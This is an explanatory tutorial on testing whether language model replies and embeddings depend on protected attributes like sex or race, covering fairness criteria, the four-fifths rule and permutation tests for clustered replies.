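# Testing whether embeddings and generated text depend on protected attributes

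## What it means for a model's output to depend on a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. A language model's input can contain signs of the attribute, such as a user's name at the end of a request, a women's college on a CV, or a parliamentary speech that reveals who gave it. An audit for dependence tests whether the model's output carries information about the attribute. The output may be text (a reply, a summary), a ranking, or a vector of numbers that the model uses to represent a text. Auditors use statistical tests rather than reading a few outputs side by side, because a language model's output varies even when its input does not. X denotes the output and A denotes the protected attribute.

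### Embeddings and random replies

An embedding is a vector, usually of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a model uses to represent a text or other input. Embedding models are designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation in different words. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

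A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z_i, the logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 1, the software would draw the first 73% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, it should always choose the token with the highest logit.

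Some randomness remains even at temperature 0. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the logits vary between identical requests because each request shares a batch with other users' requests, and successive requests often run on different processors. Anthropic's API documentation for its Claude models warns that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature the user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

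A model's reply to a fixed prompt is one draw from a probability distribution over texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible replies of 50 tokens. That is too many to list, so even auditors who have the model's weights have to work from samples.

### What an auditor can see

What else the auditor can see depends on their level of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use three terms from software testing to describe these levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes). Grey-box access lies between the two and might include embeddings or token probabilities.

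If a model's weights are open, an auditor can use its internal vector for a text as X and compute the exact probability of any reply. An auditor who can only reach the model through an interface usually gets just the text and has to embed it with a separate model.

A few interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. OpenAI's limit was 20 when Lee and Jeon (2025) used its interface for *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*. Newer closed models often return none. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".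 Tests that need only the reply text therefore apply most widely. They also rely on repeated queries, which, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, show how the system would behave in actual use.

### A running example

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied OpenAI's own models by sending the same requests under different user names. One request asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The proportion of replies using each meaning changed with the name, but this difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". Those models are old now, but the design is still standard. It comes from a labour-market experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50%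 more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

A simplified test is enough to explain the theory. It uses one request and two lists of first names, one typical of women and one typical of men. In each trial, the auditor picks a name at random from one list, signs the request with it, sends it in a fresh conversation, keeps the first reply and converts that reply to a vector with a fixed embedding model. After n trials per list, the auditor has two sets of n vectors. X is the vector from a trial, and A is the list the name came from, coded 0 or 1.

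The auditor stops at the first reply because, as Eloundou and colleagues note, a real user's later messages would depend on what the chatbot had already written. The auditor also mixes the two lists in random order. If one list ran after the other, a change to the model halfway through the audit could look like an effect of the names. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and detected likely changes at several providers.

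Here, A records which list a name came from, so it is only as good a proxy for sex as the names are. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues to the same group produce different average outcomes.

### Independence and equality of distributions

X and A are independent if, for every set S of possible outputs and every group a,

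P(X ∈ S and A = a) = P(X ∈ S) × P(A = a).

With two groups, the output X is independent of the attribute A exactly when X has the same distribution in both groups. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of X in the two groups, and let π, strictly between 0 and 1, be the share of group 1. If X and A are independent, then P(X ∈ S, A = a) = P(X ∈ S)P(A = a) for every set S and each group a, and dividing both sides by P(A = a) gives P₀(S) = P(X ∈ S) = P₁(S). Conversely, if P₀ = P₁, the overall probability of S, (1 − π)P₀(S) + πP₁(S), equals the probability of S within each group. Multiplying by the share of either group gives the equation for independence.

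So a test of independence between an output and a two-valued attribute is a two-sample test, which tests whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The two-sample form is more natural in the running example because the auditor decides how many requests each list gets, so A is not random.

*Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's output as a function of its input, its training data and sampling noise. In the example, the training data are the same for both lists, the sampling noise doesn't depend on the list, and the inputs differ only in the name, so any difference between P₀ and P₁ comes from the name. When men and women write their own requests, the content of the requests may differ too, and the auditor has to adjust for it.

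### Null hypothesis, p-value, level and power

The null hypothesis is the statement that a test is designed to refute, here P₀ = P₁. The alternative is that the two distributions differ in some way.

An auditor can learn almost nothing by comparing one reply from each list. Suppose, as Eloundou and colleagues do, that the ECE request gets education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. Then a random pair of replies has a 25% chance of giving the woman education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype, and a 25% chance of the reverse.

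The symmetry suggests a crude test. Collect pairs, one reply from each list, and keep only those in which the topics differ. Under the null hypothesis each of these is a fair coin toss between the stereotyped and the reversed order. Suppose ten such pairs turn up and nine follow the stereotype. Ten fair tosses give nine or more heads with probability 11/1024, about 0.011. This is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is a different quantity and would need a prior.)

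The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. This threshold, called the level, is the stated upper limit on the probability of reporting dependence when there is none. In the coin test, eight pairs out of ten would give a p-value of 0.055, so the auditor rejects only at nine or ten, and the true false alarm rate is about 1%.

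Power is the probability that a test reports dependence when it exists, and it varies with the size of the difference and the sample size. Suppose women's names draw education projects two times in three and men's names one time in three. Among pairs with differing topics, four in five would then follow the stereotype. The chance that nine or more out of ten such pairs do so is 38%, so the test would miss this very large difference more often than it detected it. With a hundred such pairs, it would almost always detect the difference.

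### Equal averages, different distributions

Many audits score each output and compare the group averages, which can miss differences in how the scores are distributed. Suppose a grader rates how technical each reply is from 0 to 10. Four replies to one group score 5, 5, 5 and 5, and four replies to the other score 2, 8, 2 and 8, so both groups average 5. If this pattern held in larger samples, the first group would consistently get moderately technical replies, while the second would get either basic or highly technical ones.

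Comparing the spread as well would catch this case, but there are others that no feature reveals by itself. Suppose replies differ in topic and in style, in these proportions:

| Reply | List 0 | List 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Education, plain | 50% | 0% |
| Education, technical | 0% | 50% |
| Engineering, plain | 0% | 50% |
| Engineering, technical | 50% | 0% |

Each list gets education as the topic half the time and plain language half the time. An auditor who checks topic and style separately finds no difference between the lists, although the two together identify the list without error. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and groups may differ only in combinations of them, which is the main reason to test whole distributions.

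Spread can differ between groups in real output. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had ChatGPT produce 52,000 short texts about Americans of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They measured spread by embedding the texts and computing cosine similarities between those from the same prompt. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, while the gap between women and men was only 0.037. The direction held under six other ways of embedding the texts. The reported significance is less reliable, because each prompt's 124,750 pairs come from only 500 texts and the analysis treats them much like separate observations. The study also used texts about groups, whereas the running example concerns replies to users.

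Lee and Jeon repeated the comparison on six later models and found the expected racial difference in five and the expected sex difference in five. They also measured how uncertain each model was about its next token. None of the six showed a significant difference between the sexes on that measure, so an audit of token uncertainty alone would have missed the sex difference.

### Functions preserve independence

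An embedding is a function of the reply, and so is a score. If X is independent of A, then f(X) is independent of A for every function f. To prove it, take any set S and let R be the set of outputs that f sends into S. Then

P(f(X) ∈ S and A = a) = P(X ∈ R and A = a)
= P(X ∈ R) × P(A = a) = P(f(X) ∈ S) × P(A = a).

The contrapositive of the rule justifies testing on embeddings. If the embeddings of the replies depend on A, the replies do too, however poor the embedding model. A test that rejects independence from A for the embeddings at level 0.05 therefore also rejects it for the text at that level.

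Replies can depend on A even when their embeddings show no difference between groups. A function that maps every reply to the same vector, for example, makes any two groups look identical. If a chatbot gave one list the first of the two radiation sentences and the other list the second, the replies would depend completely on A, but a good embedding of meaning would give them nearly identical vectors. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a non-rejection as "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity measure. A non-rejection can also result from low power, and the p-value cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations.

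The proof assumes that f has no access to A except through X. An embedding model breaks this assumption if it was trained on the replies under test with the group labels in view, but not if it was trained on other data. A grader breaks it if it is told the groups. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether pairs of replies showed a harmful stereotype. When they told it which reply had gone to which group, it flagged nearly any difference, and often flagged the same pair again after they swapped the groups, so they hid the groups from it. The proof still holds if a grader adds its own randomness, as long as that randomness is unrelated to A.

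### Dependence and harm

A reply that greets the user by name depends on A, but few people would object. An auditor can delete names before embedding, which the rule for functions permits, but other harmless differences will remain. Exact equality is also a strict standard. A name is part of the input, and almost any change to the input shifts the token probabilities slightly, so a large enough sample may well reveal a difference too small to matter.

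Independence also does not guarantee decent treatment, since a chatbot that insulted every user in the same way would satisfy it. Independence is only one of several proposed criteria for fairness.

Deciding which differences are harmful requires judging their content. Eloundou and colleagues found models writing stories with female protagonists for female users and recommending Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names. Some would call that stereotyping and others good service. After subtracting reversed stereotypes, they estimated that harmful gender stereotypes appeared in less than 0.1% of reply pairs over random English prompts, though the rate exceeded 2% for one older model when asked to write a story. They found no significant difference between groups in the quality of replies. These figures depend on the grading model, whose ratings matched human ratings closely for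 gender and less closely for race. The researchers also say they cannot determine how the differences affect users' lives.

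## Fairness criteria written as independence statements

Most of the other criteria are also independence statements, but they compare the groups with another variable held fixed. Researchers first wrote them for yes-or-no decisions, where each compares a few rates across groups. The formulas also apply when X is a vector or a text, although some are harder to use.

X ⊥ A means that X and A are independent. X ⊥ A | Y means that they are conditionally independent given Y, so once Y is known, A adds no information about X.

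### Three criteria for decisions

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications. X is 1 if the model selects an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Y, the true outcome, is 1 if the applicant is qualified.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is X ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no decision it means equal selection rates:

P(X = 1 | A = 0) = P(X = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds is X ⊥ A | Y. Qualified applicants must have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so must unqualified applicants:

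P(X = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(X = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and y = 0

The rate for qualified applicants is the true positive rate, and the rate for unqualified applicants is the false positive rate.

Sufficiency swaps the decision X and the outcome Y, requiring Y ⊥ A | X. Among selected applicants, the share who are qualified must be the same in both groups, and the same must hold among rejected applicants. When X is a score between 0 and 1, the usual version is calibration within groups, which requires that a fraction s of the people with score s in each group have Y = 1. This implies sufficiency because the fraction depends only on the score.

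In the following example, each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 25 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 25 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds, but equalised odds fails. An employer could produce these numbers by reading one group's applications carefully and selecting from the other group at random. Sufficiency also fails, because 80% of the people selected from group 0 are qualified, compared with 50% of those selected from group 1.

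### When the criteria conflict

This employer could satisfy all three criteria by screening group 1 as accurately as group 0, but only because half of each group is qualified. Suppose instead that 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are qualified, and that the model selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. Equalised odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the model selects 56% of group 0 and 38% of group 1. Sufficiency also fails because 86% of those selected from group 0 are qualified, compared with 63% from group 1.

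Greater accuracy would not remove the whole conflict. A model that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised odds and sufficiency, but it would select 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, so demographic parity would still fail. To see this in general, let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of qualified applicants, both strictly between 0 and 1, and let t and u be the true and false positive rates, equal across groups as equalised odds requires. The selection rate in group a is

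t·b_a + u·(1 − b_a) = u + (t − u)·b_a.

If b₀ and b₁ differ, the selection rates can match only when t = u, which makes the decision independent of whether an applicant is qualified. Sufficiency requires selected applicants in both groups to have the same odds of being qualified, but these odds are (t/u) × b_a/(1 − b_a), which differ whenever b₀ and b₁ do. A similar calculation applies to rejected applicants, so equalised odds and sufficiency can hold together only if the model is always right or always wrong.

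Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot hold together at all when b₀ and b₁ differ. If both held, the share of qualified applicants in group a would be

b_a = P(Y = 1 | X = 1)·P(X = 1) + P(Y = 1 | X = 0)·P(X = 0),

and the right-hand side is the same for both groups.

An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion, and two of the three depend on how accurately Y was recorded. If Y comes from supervisors who marked one group down unfairly, a model that reproduces their ratings exactly satisfies both equalised odds and sufficiency.

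### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Employment lawyers usually compare selection rates using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the last example it is 0.38/0.56, or 0.68. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The screen's ratio is below 0.8 even though the screen treats equally qualified applicants alike.

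A low ratio does not settle a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains that the employer can answer a proven disparity by showing that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can then point to an equally effective alternative with less impact. The argument thus moves from X ⊥ A towards comparing people with similar job-related characteristics.

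The rule's legal standing is now weak. In the same opinion, issued in June 2026, the US Justice Department calls the guidelines unconstitutional but notes that they are "still in effect today". Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Employers can still face disparate-impact claims because the opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

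The ratio also does not account for sample size. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds of this kind produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

### From decisions to vectors and text

Demographic parity is one equation for a yes-or-no decision. For a text or an embedding, it requires the distributions P₀ and P₁ to be equal, which means one equation for every set S of possible outputs. An auditor can still compute an impact ratio by choosing one set, such as the replies that encourage the user to apply for a senior post, and comparing how often each group gets a reply in that set. This ratio does not measure disparities in other sets.

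Equalised odds needs a true outcome Y, such as the patient's disease in a medical case. A cover letter or a story has no such outcome. For medical cases, equalised odds means that patients with the same disease get replies from the same distribution whichever group they belong to. Checking this requires a test of conditional independence.

Sufficiency is harder to audit through an embedding. If X ⊥ A | Y, then f(X) ⊥ A | Y for any function f, by the same proof as for plain independence. But Y ⊥ A | X does not imply Y ⊥ A | f(X). If each reply names the patient's disease correctly, the patient's group adds no information about the disease once the reply is known, so sufficiency holds for the text. If an embedding model then maps all the replies to the same vector, and the disease is more common in one group, the group does help to predict the disease, so sufficiency fails for the embeddings.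 A failure of demographic parity or equalised odds in the embeddings is therefore also a failure in the text, while a failure of sufficiency may come from the embedding model alone.

### Holding the source text fixed

Demographic parity is often too strict for a model that works on people's own words. If women and men in a parliament speak on different subjects, accurate summaries of their speeches will differ too. Let Z be the source text, here the speech. Independence given the source text is X ⊥ A | Z, or

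P(X ∈ S | Z = z, A = 0) = P(X ∈ S | Z = z, A = 1)

for every set S and every text z that both groups could have produced.

This criterion neither implies demographic parity nor follows from it. In Ferrara's example, a ranking can be correlated with gender merely because gender is correlated with education, and a ranking that looks fair on average can still place women below men with identical qualifications.

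The criterion X ⊥ A | Z also holds automatically when Z is the complete text of the speech and a fixed model receives nothing else, because the summary X then depends only on the speech and on sampling noise. It holds even if the model detects women's speeches from their wording and summarises them badly. The criterion can fail only if the model gets another cue, such as the speaker's name, or if Z contains only part of the information in the text, such as its topic.

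### Changing only the cue

Counterfactual prompts are identical except for a cue to the protected attribute. Let w be a request with a blank for the cue, and let w(0) and w(1) be the two completed prompts. Counterfactual invariance requires

P(X ∈ S | w(0)) = P(X ∈ S | w(1))

for every request w and every set S. In the running example, with a single request and randomly chosen names, this is the same as X ⊥ A. With many requests it is stricter, because differences can cancel. A chatbot might steer women towards teaching in reply to one request and men towards teaching in reply to another, and the pooled replies could still have the same distribution in both groups.

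Auditors often use a weaker version that scores pairs of replies. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as E[d(X₀, X₁)] ≤ ε, where X₀ and X₁ are the replies to the two prompts, d measures how much they differ, and ε is a tolerance. The authors object that this version ignores the randomness of the replies. In the ECE example, let d be 1 if the two replies are on different topics and 0 if they aren't. If both lists of names get education projects half the time, the replies are completely independent of the list, and the expected value of d is 0.5. If one list always gets them and the other gets them half the time, the replies depend strongly on the list, but the expected value is still 0.5.

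Xu and colleagues replace d with a measure that compares two whole lists of replies, so the variation within each group provides a baseline for the variation between groups. They call this group counterfactual fairness.

### Text scores as single functions

Many audits of text reduce each reply to a score. Common choices are sentiment (how positive the wording is), regard (how favourably the text portrays a social group) and toxicity (how insulting or hateful it is). The audit then compares group averages:

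|E[f(X) | A = 0] − E[f(X) | A = 1]| ≤ ε

Here f is the scoring model, so each of these audits tests only the average of one function of the output. A chatbot could have a sentiment gap of zero even if it warmly encouraged Jack to apply for a job as an engineer and Jackie to apply for one as an office assistant. Xu and colleagues also report little agreement on how large ε should be.

Adding more scores helps only if one of them captures the difference, and even a long vector of features can miss an obvious one. Xu and colleagues give the sentences "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat", which contain the same words the same number of times, so any method based on word counts treats them as identical.

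### Equal quality instead of equal output

Sometimes the protected attribute describes the person in the text, not the user. If a model writes biographies and A is the sex of the person each one describes, a reader can work out A from X. Then X ⊥ A is impossible unless all the biographies are about people of the same sex. Researchers who study this kind of generation have mostly checked whether the model writes about each group equally often or in the same proportions as in the real data.

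Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose comparing quality. Let R_a be the distribution of real texts about group a, and P_a the distribution of the model's texts about that group. An f-divergence measures how far apart the two are:

D_f(R_a ‖ P_a) = ∫ f(r_a(x)/p_a(x)) p_a(x) dx

The lower-case letters are densities, and f is now a convex function with f(1) = 0. (The full definition adds a term for real texts that the model could never produce.) The divergence is zero if the distributions are equal. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which language models minimise in ordinary training. Equalised generative treatment requires the model to be about equally far from the real texts for each group:

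|D_f(R₀ ‖ P₀) − D_f(R₁ ‖ P₁)| ≤ δ

Matching the group proportions does not ensure that a model represents each group equally well. When the proportions match, the overall divergence is the average of the group divergences, weighted by group size, so it can be acceptable even when one group is modelled badly. In a simple example with two equal-sized groups, Vérine and colleagues found models with an overall divergence of 1 and group divergences of 0.02 and 1.98.

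They then had small Llama and Gemma models write biographies of men and women in the same proportions as Wikipedia's. They embedded the texts and measured precision (the share of the model's texts that fall where real ones do) and recall (the share of real texts that fall where the model's do). Scores for men and women differed by up to 25 percentage points in precision and 15 in recall. Precision was usually higher for women and recall was usually higher for men, which suggests that the biographies of women were more realistic but less varied.

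If the model can't get below a certain divergence for the harder group, meeting the criterion means raising the easier group's divergence to roughly the same level, which makes the model fit that group worse. Vérine and colleagues tried focusing training on whichever group is worse off. In the larger Llama model, this reduced the sum of the two gaps from 40.4 to 35.1 points, but simply giving more weight to the under-represented group did about as well.

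Equalised generative treatment is not an independence statement, because it allows the texts about each group to differ completely. A model could satisfy it by performing equally badly for both groups. A model that perfectly copied the real texts, including any prejudice in them, would also satisfy it.

### Whether independence is the right goal

Some correct answers differ by group. The US military draft has applied only to men, so a model that gave the same answer about whether a man and a woman could be drafted would satisfy counterfactual invariance but be wrong about one of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has neglected such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

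Their own benchmarks pair 1,000 questions where the right answer singles out a group with 1,000 where it doesn't. One asks which headpiece a shop with a ban on headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the answer is the cap. Wang and colleagues score a model in two ways:

- Difference awareness is c/1,000, where c is the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the right group.
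- Contextual awareness is c/(c + e), where e is the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly singles out a group.

A model that always answered "no difference" would get every question of the second kind right but score zero on difference awareness. Wang and colleagues also found that prompting a model to correct its own bias can make it worse at recognising differences.

The objection is strongest for questions of law and fact. Half of the benchmarks rest on value judgements, such as whether more effort should be made to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute these judgements. Conditional criteria also avoid part of the objection. If Y is the correct answer, a model that always gives it satisfies X ⊥ A | Y, no matter how much the answers differ by group.

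In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models often recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and value-based benchmark. The score counts only questions where different treatment is correct, so a prompt that made models differentiate more often on all questions could also raise it.

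A similar problem arises when a model's output is supposed to describe a population. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) audited a data set of one million fictional Koreans that Nvidia released for uses such as simulated surveys. Women make up 29.3% of plant and machine operators in the data set, compared with 9.7% in official statistics. They are also over-represented among managers and under-represented among clerical workers. Sex and occupation are therefore closer to independent in the data set than in South Korea.

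Two reasonable checks give opposite results for the plant operators. The data set has too few women under Bae's version of the four-fifths rule, which accepts a share between 44.4% and 55.6%, but three times too many compared with the official figures. Bae calls the departure from official figures "a fidelity signal, not a fairness verdict", because one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether it reflects a deliberate attempt to avoid stereotypes or a failure to model the population. The overall finding also depends on how one sorts job titles into official categories. Under one mapping, the association between sex and occupation is 58% as strong as in the official data, below Bae's cut-off of 70%. Under another, it is 73% as strong, which is above the cut-off but still clearly weaker than in the official data.

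Tests of independence are still useful despite both arguments, because independence can be a null hypothesis without being a goal. An auditor who rejects it knows that the replies differ, including in any ways that no one thought to score, and can then read them to see what the differences are and whether they are justified. Where the answers ought to differ, as with the draft, the auditor should expect a rejection. If the test doesn't reject there, either the model's answers don't reflect a real difference or the sample is too small to show that they do.

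## How shuffling the group labels gives a valid p-value

The coin test for the ECE request gave a p-value because we know how a fair coin behaves. With embeddings, how far apart two groups of replies fall by chance depends on the distribution of the replies, which the auditor doesn't know. A permutation test solves this by comparing the observed difference with the differences that appear when the auditor shuffles the group labels. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935.

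### The procedure

Suppose the auditor has n reply vectors from each list of names.

1. Choose a statistic T, a number that tends to be larger when the groups differ more. Compute it with the real labels and call the result T₀.
2. Pool the 2n vectors, deal them at random into two groups of n, and compute T again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled values, T₁ to T_B.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T₀, and report p = (1 + count)/(1 + B).

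T could be the distance between the two groups' average vectors. Kernel statistics can detect more kinds of difference, but the steps are the same. If B = 999 and 12 shuffles give a value of at least T₀, then p = 13/1000 = 0.013, and the auditor rejects independence at the 0.05 level. The shuffles reuse the same replies, so they require no new calls to the model, which Rauba and colleagues note are usually the main expense.

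Their own statistic compares cosine similarities within one group with similarities between the groups. They shuffle the replies between the groups and recompute the similarities each time. Shuffling the similarities directly would be a mistake because similarities that share a reply are not independent. With 20 replies per group, each reply in the first group contributes to 19 similarities within the group and 20 between the groups.

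The 1 in the formula counts the real arrangement, which is one of the B + 1 arrangements being compared. Phipson and Smyth show that if the auditor reports count/B instead, false alarms become more frequent. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the true false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, a difference that hardly matters for a single test. But count/B can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. In their example from genetics, 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 zeros by chance alone.

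### Why the p-value is valid

Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, so if the replies are independent and P₀ = P₁, the 2n pooled replies are exchangeable. Exchangeability alone is enough to make the p-value valid.

If we fix the 2n vectors but not their order, exchangeability makes every order equally likely, so the real arrangement is itself a random shuffle. The other B arrangements are also random shuffles, independent of the real one. T₀ is therefore no more likely to be large than any of T₁ to T_B.

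Now let k be the largest whole number not above α(B + 1), where α is the level. The p-value is at most α only if no more than k of the B + 1 values, counting T₀ itself, are as large as T₀. At most k of the values can be in that position, and each has the same chance of being there. So

P(p ≤ α) ≤ k/(B + 1) ≤ α.

With B = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 50 and the bound is exactly 5%.

The guarantee holds for any sample size, any number of coordinates and any form of T. It holds even for eight replies with a thousand coordinates each, although a test on eight replies may have very little power. A poor choice of T also reduces power. If T is a constant, for example, every shuffle ties with T₀ and p is always 1.

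The auditor has to treat the real labels and the shuffled labels in the same way. If an auditor searches a thousand coordinates for the one on which the groups differ most, then runs the shuffles on that coordinate alone, false alarms become far too common, because the coordinate was chosen to maximize the difference under the real labels but not under the shuffled ones. The search has to be part of T, so the auditor has to repeat it in every shuffle.

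Keeping only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group, can produce too many small p-values, even though it may seem fairer. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* and illustrate the general problem with four scores, where T is the sum of the first two. Suppose an auditor uses only three orders: the original, one that swaps the first score with the third and the second with the fourth, and one that swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both swaps turn T into the sum of the last two scores, so p = 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum. Under the null hypothesis, this happens half the time, but a valid test would give a p-value of 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

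A restricted set of shuffles gives a valid p-value if it is a subgroup, meaning that one allowed shuffle followed by another is always an allowed shuffle. The three orders are not a subgroup, because making both swaps gives a fourth order. Ramdas and colleagues also give a corrected p-value for sets that are not subgroups.

### Replies that share a name

Suppose the auditor uses 10 names from each list and collects 100 replies per name, so each group has 1,000 replies. If no name affected the replies, all 2,000 would be exchangeable and the auditor could shuffle them freely. But a rejection would show only that some name matters, and that might be a single name the model associates with a celebrity.

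The auditor usually wants to know whether women's names and men's names in general get different replies. The null hypothesis is that they don't, but individual names can still affect the replies. Replies to the same name then resemble each other, and in the real data they all have the same group label. Shuffling the labels freely across replies splits each name's replies between the two groups, so the differences between the shuffled groups are too small.

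The design effect measures the damage for an average score. Let each score have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two replies to the same name. The sum of m such scores has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so the variance of their average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05 it is 5.95, so a group's 1,000 replies give about as much information as 168 independent ones. By a normal approximation, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level that shuffles these replies freely would give a false alarm about 42% of the time.

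Collecting more replies per name hardly helps, because m replies to one name can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent replies. Here that limit is 20 per name, or 200 for ten names. Using more names helps a great deal, since the same 1,000 replies spread over 100 names, with 10 replies each, are worth about 690 independent replies.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives a medical example of this limit. With 15 clinics per arm and a correlation of 0.05, a trial has at most a 62% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, no matter how many patients each clinic enrols.

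Correlations in language model studies are often higher than 0.05. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 replies to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts is 0.171, so the replies provide as much information as about 1,716 independent replies. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models name individuals, the correlation is 0.258, and 2,400 replies are equivalent to 407 independent ones.

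The choice of cluster can also change the conclusion of a test for name bias. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tests whether replacing one name with another shifts a search model's output more when the names signal different races. On one data set, clustering errors by profession gives a p-value for race below 0.001, while clustering them by name pair gives 0.049. Even 0.049 may be too small, because the same names appear in several pairs.

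To fix the problem, the auditor keeps each name's replies together as a block and shuffles the group labels across names. If the names are random draws from the two populations and each has the same number of replies, the 20 blocks are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so the proof applies to blocks as it did to single replies.

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) tested this kind of shuffling on simulated data from families. When relatives resembled each other in both the outcome and the explanatory variable, free shuffling gave too many false positives. Shuffles that respected the family structure kept the rate at 5%, with a small loss of power. In real brain scans, free shuffling linked body size to a few tiny regions of the cortex, but none of those links were significant under the restricted shuffles.

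Using few names limits the number of possible shuffles, and so how small the p-value can be. Ten names per list allow 184,756 relabellings, but four per list allow only 70. The auditor can then try all 70, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the distance between them, so the smallest possible p-value for a distance is 2/70, or 0.029. With three names per list, even a one-sided p-value cannot go below 0.05.

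### The same prompts in both groups

Many audits send every prompt with both kinds of name. Replies to the same prompt still resemble each other, but they are split evenly between the groups, so differences between prompts cancel out. The auditor should shuffle labels only within each prompt. These shuffles form a subgroup of all permutations of the labels, and the proof requires the replies to be exchangeable only within each prompt.

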